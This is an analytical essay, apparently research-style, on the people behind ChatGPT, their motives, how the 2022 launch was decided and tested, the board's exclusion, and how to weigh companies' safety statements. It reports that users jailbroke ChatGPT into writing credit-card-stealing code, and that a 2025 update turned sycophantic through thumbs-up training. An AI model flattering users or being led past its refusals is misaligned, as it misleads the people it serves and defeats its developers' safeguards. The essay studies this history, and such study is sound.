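The order of the names may show who did most. Schulman comes first, followed by eleven people in alphabetical order of first name, but the names after that are not alphabetical. These first twelve, who include Hilton, look like a core team, although OpenAI did not label them as one. Ouyang is 31st, Lowe 37th and Leike 49th, which would make sense if the alignment team mostly contributed a method and data that Schulman's group then used. That is a guess from the layout of a web page, and the later names may follow some other rule.

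A credit also doesn't show how much someone contributed. Schulman is an author of the InstructGPT paper, yet he told the podcast TalkRL that he wasn't a core contributor and had mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and training details. Someone on the ChatGPT list could likewise have worked on it for a year or for a few days. Jeff Wu and Xu Jiang, who were primary authors of InstructGPT and also worked on WebGPT, are missing from the list, although OpenAI built ChatGPT with nearly the same method as InstructGPT and some of the same data.

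The list also does not show who had authority. It omits Sam Altman, who could have stopped the launch, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who according to Hilton had recently begun spending half his time on safety.

A list of credits rarely shows who disagreed. In his August 2022 post, Hilton wrote that if he had to choose between OpenAI speeding up or slowing down its capabilities work, he would probably choose slowing down, all else equal, though he was very unsure. Altman had reviewed a draft of the post. Three months later, Hilton was listed fourth in the credits for ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to speed up the industry. He may have argued against parts of the launch, or thought that releasing a chatbot based on an existing model was different from training a bigger one.

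### What WebGPT was for

WebGPT is the best test of whether outsiders can infer people's motives from their projects, because several people who worked on it explained their motives, which differed from what a well-informed critic had guessed.

The model received a question and a text version of a web page. It could search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote passages. It then wrote an answer citing the passages it had quoted. The first two steps of training were similar to InstructGPT's and used about 6,000 demonstrations of people browsing and answering. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular answers on Reddit 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative,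 since a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to say anything.

Hilton said he led the project to explore truthfulness and scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. The questions covered science, history and current events, and the people comparing answers often knew little about the topic. The references served both aims by letting them check a claim against its source without doing the research themselves. Even so, Schulman said a single comparison might take half an hour.

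Hilton (2022) gave the longer argument in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He wanted language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", which he defined as claims that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known better. He thought this problem was usefully similar to aligning far more powerful AI. In both cases, for example, rare failures matter, and simply training a model to please human judges eventually stops working. He saw early signs of this limit to training with WebGPT, and expected researchers to need AI systems that help people find faults in other systems' answers.

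He also described an assistant, much like ChatGPT, that he hoped to build within a few years. Users would exchange text messages with it, and it could attempt almost any reasonable task. In ordinary use, 99.9% of its unhedged claims would not be negligent falsehoods, and nine out of ten AI researchers would fail to get a negligent falsehood from it in ten rounds of messages. ChatGPT came out ten months later with this format but was far less reliable, and OpenAI warned users about its false answers.

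This essay is good evidence of Hilton's motives because he wrote it before ChatGPT made the question embarrassing, and because he took the main objection seriously. He granted that truthful models would be economically valuable and could attract more investment into scaling up AI. He didn't think this was a major concern, but he wanted people pursuing the research to be "especially cautious and responsible" about publication and deployment. He also asked readers to tell him if the whole research direction was a mistake. One can still doubt his judgment, and he was writing for a forum where people respect a safety rationale. But he would hardly have needed to give this much detail about the rationale's assumptions if he had made it up.

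Schulman, another of WebGPT's authors, described its purpose somewhat differently. He told TalkRL that the team was exploring whether a language model could become a kind of agent that carries out a multi-step process, and whether it could become more truthful. He traced the first question to World of Bits, an early OpenAI project on controlling web browsers that the company had shelved because the technology wasn't ready. The second came from noticing how often GPT-3 got facts wrong. Nakano and colleagues thanked Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project. So WebGPT had a safety rationale and a capabilities rationale from the start, and some of its authors may have cared about only one.

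Habryka had classed WebGPT as capabilities research with no obvious relevance to safety. After Hilton and Christiano replied, he wrote that he was surprised it had been driven so much by people he knew reasonably well, who seemed to care mainly about safety. He had thought the case for it so weak, and its risks so obvious, that he hadn't expected such people to choose it. He said he would probably have to make "some kind of underlying update".

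As Nanda had pointed out, Habryka was confusing motives with effects. He assumed that the people who built WebGPT shared his estimate of the risks, but they did not. Habryka described WebGPT as approximately "reinforcement learning on the internet", and feared that this kind of training would produce strategic, deceptive systems that people could not supervise. Christiano answered that the training rewarded the model according to people's judgments of its answers and browsing, not according to any long-term effects it might have on the internet. He also thought that keeping a model offline added little safety, because developers would then need a smarter and more dangerous model to do the same work. Someone who believes this can work on WebGPT for safety reasons, even if Habryka is right about the risks.

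Habryka's description was also slightly inaccurate. The team tried reinforcement learning, but it helped less than picking the best of 64 answers, and adding it to that method gave no significant benefit. Nakano and colleagues did not use it in the three models they chose for their main tests. But these details matter less to his larger worry that others would copy the approach.

Habryka still made some inferences about motives. He said he had predicted the actions of most people at OpenAI better by assuming that they wanted to do impressive things with AI, sometimes with "a thin safety veneer on top". Successful prediction is a fair test of a theory about motives, but his example was OpenAI's strategy for releasing its GPT models, which executives decide. Hilton had written that the leadership controlled staffing and resources and left particular research directions largely to the researchers.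 If so, Habryka's successful predictions are mostly evidence about the leadership, and much weaker evidence about why a researcher would choose to spend a year on WebGPT.

### From one question to a conversation

The motives behind WebGPT matter more if ChatGPT grew out of it. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was "effectively born" with WebGPT in December 2021. According to the article, WebGPT's conversational interface inspired the team to connect a similar one to GPT-3.5, under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5".

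There are good reasons to think ChatGPT developed from WebGPT. Half of WebGPT's authors are in ChatGPT's credits, and Schulman and Christina Kim worked on both. The Verge interviewed Kim, though working on both might have led her to see more continuity than other colleagues would.

The Verge seems to be wrong, however, that a chat interface already existed. WebGPT gave the team a reason to build one, but as published it took a single question, browsed, and wrote a single answer. In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview from May 2024, Schulman said the idea of conversation came out of the project's limitations, because people who get an answer want to ask a follow-up question, and sometimes the model should ask what they meant. He said it was clear after the first version that the next one should be conversational.

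Schulman's team built the new assistant on GPT-3.5 and worked on it for most of 2022. It could browse the web for a time, but the team put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much, and ChatGPT launched without the feature that had worried Habryka most. The team was still interested in making models aware of their limits. Early versions claimed they could send emails or call an Uber, and Schulman recalled that about 30 training examples were enough to largely stop this. He was excited that fairly simple methods could make a lot of progress on made-up answers, which many people had considered a basic flaw of language models.

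While Schulman's team worked on chat, OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still instruction following, which produced the models it sold. Schulman described chat as an alternative that people forgot about for a while after they saw what an early GPT-4 could do with instruction training. His team kept going and eventually combined the chat and instruction data. ChatGPT therefore grew out of both InstructGPT, which came from the alignment team, and WebGPT, which Hilton led for his own alignment reasons.

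WebGPT gave safety-motivated staff a second route of influence besides RLHF, but probably a weaker one. Even without WebGPT, OpenAI would very likely have tried a chatbot. Schulman himself pointed out that Google had already published two, Meena and LaMDA, and about 8% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by purpose were already for chat. WebGPT's main contribution may have been to gather a group of people who cared whether a chatbot's answers were true and had a year's practice at training models to give true answers.

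### What John Schulman wanted

Schulman's motives matter more than Hilton's. He co-founded OpenAI and invented PPO, the algorithm used in the third step of RLHF. Manke, writing for the University of California, Berkeley, reported that Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. Schulman also helped decide when to release it.

Christiano was confident that John Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or an equivalent anyway, partly because Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that this proved little, since Schulman was himself motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano doubted this, because "John wants to make useful stuff".

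Schulman had by then said a fair amount in public about his views, most relevantly in *Frequent arguments about alignment*, a 2021 imaginary dialogue between a sceptic and an advocate of alignment research, in which he mostly sided with the advocate. The advocate warns that smarter models will become better at seeming helpful when they are not, and will eventually be able to deceive people on purpose. The advocate also argues that a powerful model trained to maximise how long people spend talking to a chatbot could do a lot of damage, and wants companies to have dedicated alignment teams, which can defend such work when something else would pay better in the short term.

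The sceptic objects that much alignment research could just as well be product development. The advocate agrees that nobody can fully separate the two, and gives training GPT-3 to follow instructions as an example of alignment work that also has many commercial uses.

This counts against Habryka's guess. A year and a half before ChatGPT, Schulman already accepted much of what Habryka thought would have deterred him, and he carried on. Habryka could reply that "useful for many commercial applications" is a milder claim than saying RLHF was what was holding the whole industry back. The stronger claim, along with an argument that faster sales would bring danger closer, might have deterred Schulman. But nothing he said before the launch suggests he saw commercial usefulness as a drawback.

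On 18 October 2022, six weeks before the launch, TalkRL's host, Robin Chauhan, published an interview in which he asked Schulman why he had moved to human feedback. Schulman said GPT-3 had amazed him, and that the next frontier was making language models "actually useful". He said the models were clever but weren't necessarily trying to do what people wanted, and he defined alignment as mostly the problem of getting a model to try to do the right thing. On that definition, making a model useful and aligning it are largely the same job.

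He also had longer-term concerns. He agreed with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had served on his doctoral committee, that powerful AI should remain uncertain about what people want and so act cautiously. He was working on models that criticise other models' answers to help people judge those answers, a form of scalable oversight. He expected AI to do most jobs better than people in about five years, with a gradual transition over the following decade or so.

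Habryka therefore seems right that Schulman cared about safety, and Christiano seems right about what he would have done. Schulman was probably safety-motivated in the loose sense, but there is less evidence that existential risk was a main reason for his work. His stated reason for taking up human feedback was usefulness, and someone with that goal could build a popular chatbot without neglecting safety.

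### Later moves

Leike's motives are easier to establish, because his work on alignment went back at least to the 2017 paper on human preferences. The Verge credited him with a crucial role in refining ChatGPT's conversational abilities and in making its answers match what users expected. His resignation in 2024, when he complained that safety had lost out to products, fits this record but adds little to it, and it doesn't show that he opposed the launch. By the end of 2024, according to The Verge, OpenAI had grown to roughly 2,000 employees and had a product bringing in $4 billion. Someone could willingly help a research company release a free preview and still object to how the preview's success changed the company.

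The people who built ChatGPT also did not know what it would lead to. In an internal poll before the launch, most employees greatly underestimated how many people would use it. A researcher who in 2024 regretted the race between AI companies may have had the same values two years earlier and not seen the race coming.

Schulman left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying publicly that he wanted to concentrate more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He added that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, which counts against reading his departure as a protest. His choice of Anthropic is ambiguous evidence of his motives, since the company both does a great deal of alignment research and competes with OpenAI to build and sell the most capable models.

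In February 2025, after about six months, he left Anthropic too and joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer when ChatGPT came out. Anyone judging his 2022 motives by his latest employer would have been fairly confident in autumn 2024 that he had put safety first, and much less confident by the following spring.

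## How the release was decided and what was checked first

By the autumn of 2022, Schulman's team at OpenAI had a working assistant built on GPT-3.5, and the company had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model that the public knew nothing about. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI had originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, and that in November it still expected to release GPT-4 in January. It released the weaker model first. The people involved give different accounts of who decided this, when and why.

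### Shelved and revived

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by" the chatbot, in a February 2023 article that Willison (2025) quotes. Forbes reported that Altman and his colleagues shelved it in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion set off a boom elsewhere.

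The Verge reported a debate that sounds like part of the same episode. The team knew the model was limited and considered launching a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. Altman didn't say the chatbot had been shelved when he told Stratechery the story. He recalled that people used to GPT-4 no longer thought much of GPT-3.5, and feared that nobody would care about a product based on it. These accounts fit together if OpenAI put the general chatbot aside for some weeks while it tried narrower products, and expected to return to it once GPT-4 was ready.

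OpenAI had little sign of demand for a chatbot. It had shown one at Microsoft's developer conference earlier that year and got almost no reaction. The team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, recalled that about 10% of them, or around five people, used it every day. Two of the testers, both startup founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team only later saw this as a promising sign. Galactica, a bot from Meta, had just gone offline after making up scientific research, and some of the team wanted to wait until they had something more polished.

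Altman wanted to release the chat interface early, before GPT-4, so that people could get used to it first. He thought that if OpenAI released the two together, people would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, meaning that it could pass for a person in conversation. According to Fedus and his colleague Christina Kim, Altman and Schulman also believed in getting AI into people's hands quickly.

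Other accounts give competition a larger role. According to The Verge's summary, The New York Times reported that some of the team worried other companies would release chatbots first. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* excerpts a 2025 article from The Atlantic, which says some employees were nervous that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. According to the article, Altman went ahead because he hoped to beat a competitor and wanted to see how ordinary people would use the chatbot.

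The dates don't match either. According to The Verge, Schulman made the final decision with two weeks of November left, and the team then cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. The introduction to a Lenny's Newsletter interview with Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, puts the decision ten days before the launch. Altman thought the decision came shortly after Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November that year. That can't be right if the team gave up the holiday to prepare. He also remembered returning from a vacation to find that his staff were about to launch the product as "Chat with GPT-3.5", a name he immediately rejected. He may have confused the decision to launch with the decision about the name.

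In a podcast episode from OpenAI (2025), Mark Chen, by then the company's chief research officer, said there was still "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch. In what he called a famous story at OpenAI, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen described the worry as being about whether the world would respond to such a mediocre chatbot, not about safety. On the same episode, Turley also described the argument as one about whether the product was good enough.

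So most of the known resistance to the launch was about quality. Some of the employees who thought the company was rushing may have been worried about safety, but none of these accounts names anyone who argued that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release.

### "Let's do it"

Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. Altman told Stratechery that most people were against releasing the GPT-3.5 version and that "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'". The reliability of each account depends on what the speaker could have known and stood to gain.

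| Who | What they say | How they knew | What might colour the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and Kim, in The Verge | Schulman had the deciding vote and chose the date; Altman pushed for early release too | Both worked on ChatGPT | They still worked for OpenAI, while Schulman had left for a rival |
| Altman, in Stratechery | He overrode the doubts of most staff | He was chief executive | The story makes him look far-sighted, and he told it after ChatGPT had succeeded |
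| Brockman and Forbes, in Willison | Nobody was very impressed; OpenAI shelved the chatbot and then revived it | Brockman was president | Low expectations make the success more remarkable, but this is the earliest account |
| The Atlantic, in Briefly | Altman went ahead despite nervous staff, hoping to beat a competitor | Reporting on OpenAI's employees | Unhappy employees may be more willing to talk to reporters |
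| Chen, on the podcast from OpenAI | The launch was still in doubt the night before | He was on the research staff, but was retelling a well-known story | It was the company's own podcast |

Fedus and Kim are probably the best witnesses to what happened in November. They were on the team, and they credited Schulman, who had left for Anthropic, rather than Altman, the chief executive who still employed them. But their account and Altman's can both be true. Schulman ran the team and could say whether the chatbot was ready and when to release it. Altman could have stopped the release but didn't. The "deciding vote" need not have been a formal vote.

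If Schulman had never worked on the project, Altman might have had no ChatGPT to release. Schulman had kept the chat project going and resisted narrowing the product. Altman said OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot since before it launched its API, so it would surely have built one eventually, but perhaps only with GPT-4.

It's harder to say what would have happened if Schulman had built the chatbot and then argued for waiting. Altman would have had to overrule Schulman, a co-founder and the head of the team, along with most of the staff. He had the authority to do that and his own reasons for wanting an early launch, but he could also easily have waited for GPT-4. An objection from Schulman would quite likely have been enough to delay the launch.

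Altman expected GPT-4 in January 2023, and OpenAI released it in mid-March. If a chatbot would have come out with GPT-4 anyway, Schulman's push brought the launch forward by roughly one to three and a half months. It could have brought the launch forward by more if Forbes was right that OpenAI had dropped the general chatbot and might not have come back to it.

Schulman was safety-motivated at least in the loose sense, and on this evidence he used his influence to bring the launch forward. This doesn't prove he put safety second, because someone who thinks the public should be introduced to AI gradually, and that researchers learn most from real use, could push for an early release for safety reasons. Fedus and Kim's account of his reasons is too brief to show how much he was thinking about harm.

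### The people who had left

Safety-motivated people outside the company may also have affected the date. In The Atlantic's account, Altman was trying to release before a competitor did. The most likely competitor is Anthropic, whose founders knew OpenAI's methods and were holding back their own chatbot, Claude. If fear of Claude led OpenAI to release sooner, the people who left in 2020 to found Anthropic may have influenced the launch date as much as the alignment researchers who stayed.

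Competition with Anthropic may not explain the launch. OpenAI had several other rivals to worry about, since Google had LaMDA, DeepMind had Sparrow, and Meta had just shown that it was willing to release a language model to the public. Stable Diffusion, which according to Forbes helped change minds at OpenAI, had nothing to do with Anthropic. When Altman explained the decision to Stratechery, he talked about public shock and getting the chatbot out before the holidays, and didn't mention any rival. However, a chief executive has good reason to leave out a motive that makes the launch look rushed.

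If Anthropic did speed up OpenAI, that was also unintended, since its founders were holding Claude back. But OpenAI may not have known that Claude would stay unreleased, and a rumour of a rival product can make a company hurry as much as a real launch date. Like Schulman, Anthropic could have sped OpenAI up by a few months at most, because OpenAI had a GPT-4 chatbot coming anyway.

The departures could also have mattered because some of the people who left had argued with OpenAI's leaders over safety, and they were no longer there to do so in November 2022. No one knows whether they would have opposed releasing an existing model as a chatbot. Jan Leike, the head of alignment at the time, publicly defended the launch afterwards.

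### What the board knew

In principle, OpenAI's nonprofit board was the body best placed to slow a release, but several of its members have said under oath that they never had an opportunity to do so.

Their testimony comes from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early funders, brought against the company and Altman, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported on Helen Toner's video deposition, which the jury saw on 6 May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, adds that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said she wasn't surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". She had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the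 board oversee the company.

Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, also testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She told the court that "our mandate was to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us", and that the board's main way of doing so was in doubt. Shivon Zilis, a third director, said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. She said this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally.

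None of the three is a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and have an interest in showing that they had cause. Zilis has children with Musk, a connection mentioned in the headline of Wang (2026), *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Robertson and colleagues reported that OpenAI's lawyer mocked her for remembering messages at the trial that she had not recalled in her deposition. OpenAI has argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company. On the other side, Musk's lawyer told Altman during cross-examination that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

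The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the case was about the company's turn towards profit, so the jurors could have believed everything said about ChatGPT and still found for OpenAI. Three directors with different loyalties gave the same account of a simple fact, so their account is very probably true.

The statement that the board was not told is slightly too broad, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all members. Brockman had formed an opinion of the chatbot, and Sutskever, if Chen's account is right, was testing it the night before the release. The directors who didn't know were outsiders such as Toner, McCauley and Zilis, whose job was to check on the insiders.

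Altman may not have been hiding anything. OpenAI told its staff not to treat the release as a product launch, and announced it with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman. An executive who believes he is putting a new interface on a months-old model might not think to tell the board. Zilis called the release a "whole massive thing", which was clear a week later but not on 29 November. Even if this explanation is right, the board's ability to supervise Altman was limited, because he decided which releases it needed to hear about.

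Telling the outside directors about the release beforehand would probably not have changed much. Nearly everyone who knew about it expected it to be small, and the directors would have heard the same predictions. But they might have asked what testing OpenAI had done, and someone would have had to answer in writing.

### What OpenAI tested

The main account of the checks comes from Heaven's interviews in early 2023 with Leike, Schulman and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy. They described several kinds of testing. The Verge adds some detail about the last two weeks before the release.

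Schulman said that testers outside the project had been using earlier versions for a few months and liked the product. Some of them were presumably the 50 friends and relatives whom Turley emailed every day to ask how they were getting on. This kind of trial can show whether people enjoy a chatbot and what annoys them, but it is a poor way to find out how hostile strangers would misuse it, because the developers' friends rarely try to do things like make it write malware.

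OpenAI used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", and that outside groups did the same. Kim told The Verge that most of the system existed before the final two-week sprint but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities, so the team spent much of the sprint on red teaming.

The Atlantic reported in 2023 that many employees who weren't directly involved didn't even realise the launch had happened, "including those in safety functions" (quoted in Willison, 2023). This seems to conflict with Leike's "everybody". Leike was probably exaggerating a little, and people could also have spent an afternoon attacking the model without knowing when or whether it would go public. Either way, some people whose job was safety had no say in the timing, although the head of alignment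 clearly knew what was going on.

OpenAI also compared ChatGPT with models that were already available, and this seems to have settled the decision to release it. Schulman said the biggest worry was that the model made things up, but that "you can't wait until your system is perfect to release it". InstructGPT and other available language models also made things up, so the team decided that ChatGPT would be good enough if it was more factual and safer than those models. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that it was "a bit more factual and safe", and they went ahead with the release.

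Agarwal reasoned similarly. "We didn't think of this model as a completely new risk," she told Heaven, because GPT-3.5 had been available for some time and the team considered it safe enough. Testers got unwanted answers from ChatGPT, but GPT-3.5 gave the same kinds of answer. She said "it felt fine" for a research preview.

There is a good argument behind this. Anyone who wanted GPT-3.5's help with something harmful could already pay for access to it, so a slightly better-behaved version added little to what a determined person could do. But this argument compares only the models, and the release also changed who could use them. OpenAI could vet what developers built with GPT-3.5, while anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT.

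The number of users matters as well as the type. Most guesses in the company's internal poll ran from 10,000 to 50,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. As an invented example, if one conversation in 100,000 gives someone seriously harmful help and each user has ten conversations, this happens five times with 50,000 users and 100 times with a million, although the model is equally safe in both cases. A new model could halve the rate of harmful answers, easily pass OpenAI's comparison, and still do ten times as much damage with a million users as the old model would have done with 50,000.

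A company that keeps applying this standard also never has to ask whether any of its models is safe enough in absolute terms, because each one only has to be safer than the one before. Agarwal's confidence in ChatGPT depended on GPT-3.5 having been safe enough, which she judged from its record with a much smaller and more professional group of users.

By around this time, OpenAI did have a more formal procedure, a joint safety committee with Microsoft that reviewed changes to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Agarwal, Leike and Schulman didn't mention any such committee when they explained how they had cleared ChatGPT. According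 to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and released it roughly seven months later, in March 2023. Before its own release, ChatGPT had a few months of use by friendly testers and two weeks of concentrated adversarial testing. Some of GPT-4's seven months went on building a product rather than on safety work, but OpenAI plainly treated a new model as a bigger risk than a new way of using an old one.

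After the launch, users got ChatGPT to write code for stealing credit card numbers and songs about God's love for rapist priests. Agarwal said this hadn't surprised the team, since people needed "convoluted methods" to get such results. In the same interview she said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got around the refusals. The team had known about jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and launched anyway, so by the standard it had set, these failures didn't show that the checks had gone wrong.

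### Learning from release

The case for launching with known faults is that some problems only appear once people use a system. OpenAI releases its systems in steps so that the company and the public can learn from each one, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

Leike made the safety argument most directly, telling Heaven that developers should fix the problems they can anticipate, but that "it is very hard to foresee everything that will actually happen" once people start using a system. OpenAI therefore put much of its effort into watching how people used ChatGPT and reacting. When users found a jailbreak, the company added it to its training and testing data. It also had chatbots attack each other and trained ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. On OpenAI's podcast, Chen called user feedback "an integral part of safety" and said that thinking about a product in isolation was no substitute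 for it.

Turley compared the change to the difference between hardware and software. OpenAI had released models rarely, the way a company releases a device that has to be right the first time. With ChatGPT it began making frequent updates that it could withdraw if something went wrong, so mistakes had less serious consequences.

OpenAI learned some new things from the launch. Schulman said he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and that the team could have made better choices about its training data had he known. But OpenAI already knew about many of the other problems. Leike said the team knew that jailbreaking was possible, and Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made "a lot of issues that we knew existed" become critical. This suggests that the launch mainly gave OpenAI a stronger reason to fix known problems. That was a benefit, but OpenAI could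 have chosen to fix them without a public launch.

OpenAI could also have learned a good deal from a smaller release. Five thousand strangers would have found most of the jailbreaks and asked plenty of political questions. They would have been less useful for finding rare failures, which take many conversations to show up, and for seeing what happens when a technology reaches schools and offices all at once. Turley and his colleagues expected only a few tens of thousands of users, which is close to what a cautious person might have recommended, but they didn't cap access at that number.

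Training on user feedback can also make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, telling some of them how clever they were. Chen explained that the company trains its models to give answers that earn a thumbs up, and that this can make a model sycophantic if the balance is wrong. A small group of heavy users noticed the problem, and OpenAI responded within days. Supporters of iterative deployment can point to the quick correction, but user feedback had helped to cause the problem, and Chen said that most people hadn't noticed it.

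### What OpenAI could not take back

The main objection to the launch is about how other companies reacted, and has little to do with ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could withdraw a bad model, but that wouldn't undo the reaction. The Verge reported that Google treated ChatGPT as a "code red". Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI, and by March 2023 Heaven was describing a gold rush among companies and investors. Time later wrote that Altman had "kicked off a global race for artificial intelligence supremacy". Christiano and Habryka's estimates of how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result ranged from one week to 16 weeks.

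Red teaming could not have revealed this risk, because it came from how people and companies would respond to a chatbot that worked as intended. The argument for iterative deployment assumes that the company has time to learn from one release before it makes the next. A race undermines that argument, because if rivals respond to each launch by hurrying their own, everyone has less time to learn.

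OpenAI's defenders can say that it did not foresee the race. Turley told The Verge that he would never have shipped ChatGPT just before a holiday if he had known how big the launch would be. The poll, the single tweet and the servers that crashed within hours all support his account. This defence is weaker for Altman, who has said he thought a chatbot with GPT-4 would amaze people and wanted to release the interface separately for that reason. So he had at least considered that a chatbot could cause a shock, but he misjudged how good the model had to be to cause one.

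Even so, his plan to soften the shock may have partly worked. He told Stratechery that launching first with GPT-4 would have been "a mega, mega viral moment", and that the weaker model kept demand low enough for OpenAI's servers to just about handle. On this view, the public got two smaller surprises, in November and March, instead of one very large one. The first was still big enough to alarm Google, although OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, the model that would have justified the alarm.

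How much harm the early launch did therefore depends on what a delay would have achieved. If OpenAI had waited, it would have released a chatbot with GPT-4 in early 2023, unless a competitor launched a chatbot first, and the race would probably have begun then. In the meantime, OpenAI could have done more testing and told its outside directors about the plan, and Google and Microsoft would have stayed out of the race for a few more months.

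## How a public statement can be evidence of commitment

Commitment means an organisation's readiness to give up something it values, such as speed or revenue, for alignment. Outsiders can't see that readiness, so they have to infer it from what the organisation says and does. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and defended the launch as a way of learning about safety, but a company that would give up almost nothing for safety could have said the same.

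### How far a statement should change someone's mind

A statement is evidence of commitment only if a committed organisation is more likely to make it than an uncommitted one. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability that a committed organisation would make the statement by the probability that an uncommitted one would. To update their belief, an observer multiplies the odds they started with by this ratio.

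Suppose an observer thinks a hypothetical company is equally likely to be committed to alignment or not. The company might publish a general statement that it takes AI safety seriously, delay a profitable product for six months to finish testing it, or break a safety pledge. The table gives invented probabilities for each of these actions, and for staying silent or not delaying the product.

| Evidence | Chance if committed | Chance if uncommitted | Likelihood ratio | Belief after this evidence alone |
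|---|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| No statement | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Costly delay | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% |
| No delay | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 36% |
| Broken pledge | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 25% |

The observer learns very little about a company's commitment from the general statement, because most uncommitted companies would publish one too. For the same reason, the observer would learn much more from silence.

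If the company publishes the statement and delays the product, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to 5.94 and the observer's belief rises to 86%. That is only two or three percentage points higher than with the delay alone. If the company later breaks a pledge, the odds fall by two-thirds, to 1.98 to 1, and the belief drops to 66%. The observer is still more confident than at the start, because even committed companies sometimes break pledges.

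Multiplying the ratios is valid only if an observer who already knew whether the company was committed could learn nothing from one piece of evidence about whether the other would appear. Statements from a single press office don't meet this condition. An office that has published one general statement will publish nine more whatever the company's real priorities, so each of those nine has a ratio of about 1, and the observer's belief should stay at the 54% reached after the first. Treating all ten as independent would wrongly take the belief from 50% to 85%, which is higher than the delay takes it. The same problem can affect the delay and the statement. A company that delays a product for safety will almost certainly say so, and then the announcement adds nothing and the belief stays at 83%.

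Nobody has real percentages for OpenAI or any other AI company. The calculation is still useful because it makes people ask how an uncommitted company would have behaved, a question that is easy to forget when a statement sounds sincere.

### When words alone can be believed

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that a speaker can make or go back on without penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed what such statements can convey. In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose response affects them both. They found that the sender reports exactly what it knows only if the two want the same thing. Otherwise, it at best reports which of several ranges the truth lies in.

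Their standard example can be adapted to an AI company. Suppose that commitment runs from 0 to 1, that every level is equally likely, and that each company wants the public to think its level is 0.1 higher than it is. If companies stated exact figures, they would exaggerate and the public would discount what they said. But a company can credibly say "low" if its level is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The public then estimates 0.15 for companies that say "low" and 0.65 for those that say "high". A company at exactly 0.3 would like people to think it is at 0.4, which is halfway between those estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Companies below 0.3 do better by saying "low", and those above by saying "high". If companies wanted to seem 0.25 or more above their true level, the public would learn nothing even from this crude report.

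According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when its interests match the receiver's, but talk conveys no information when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. An AI company addressing the public is close to the second case, because it will usually want to seem as committed to alignment as possible, however committed it really is. Its interests overlap more with those of an alignment researcher who is thinking of applying for a job there, because a company that doesn't intend to fund alignment work gains little by hiring someone who will find this out within a month.

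On this theory, a general statement to the public should have a ratio of 1, so the 1.19 in the invented example needs an explanation. One is that lying usually has consequences for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to information that a speaker can withhold but can't falsify. Most company statements fall in between, because some employees refuse to sign things they think are false and lawyers dislike claims that investors could sue over.

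### Costs that only some are willing to pay

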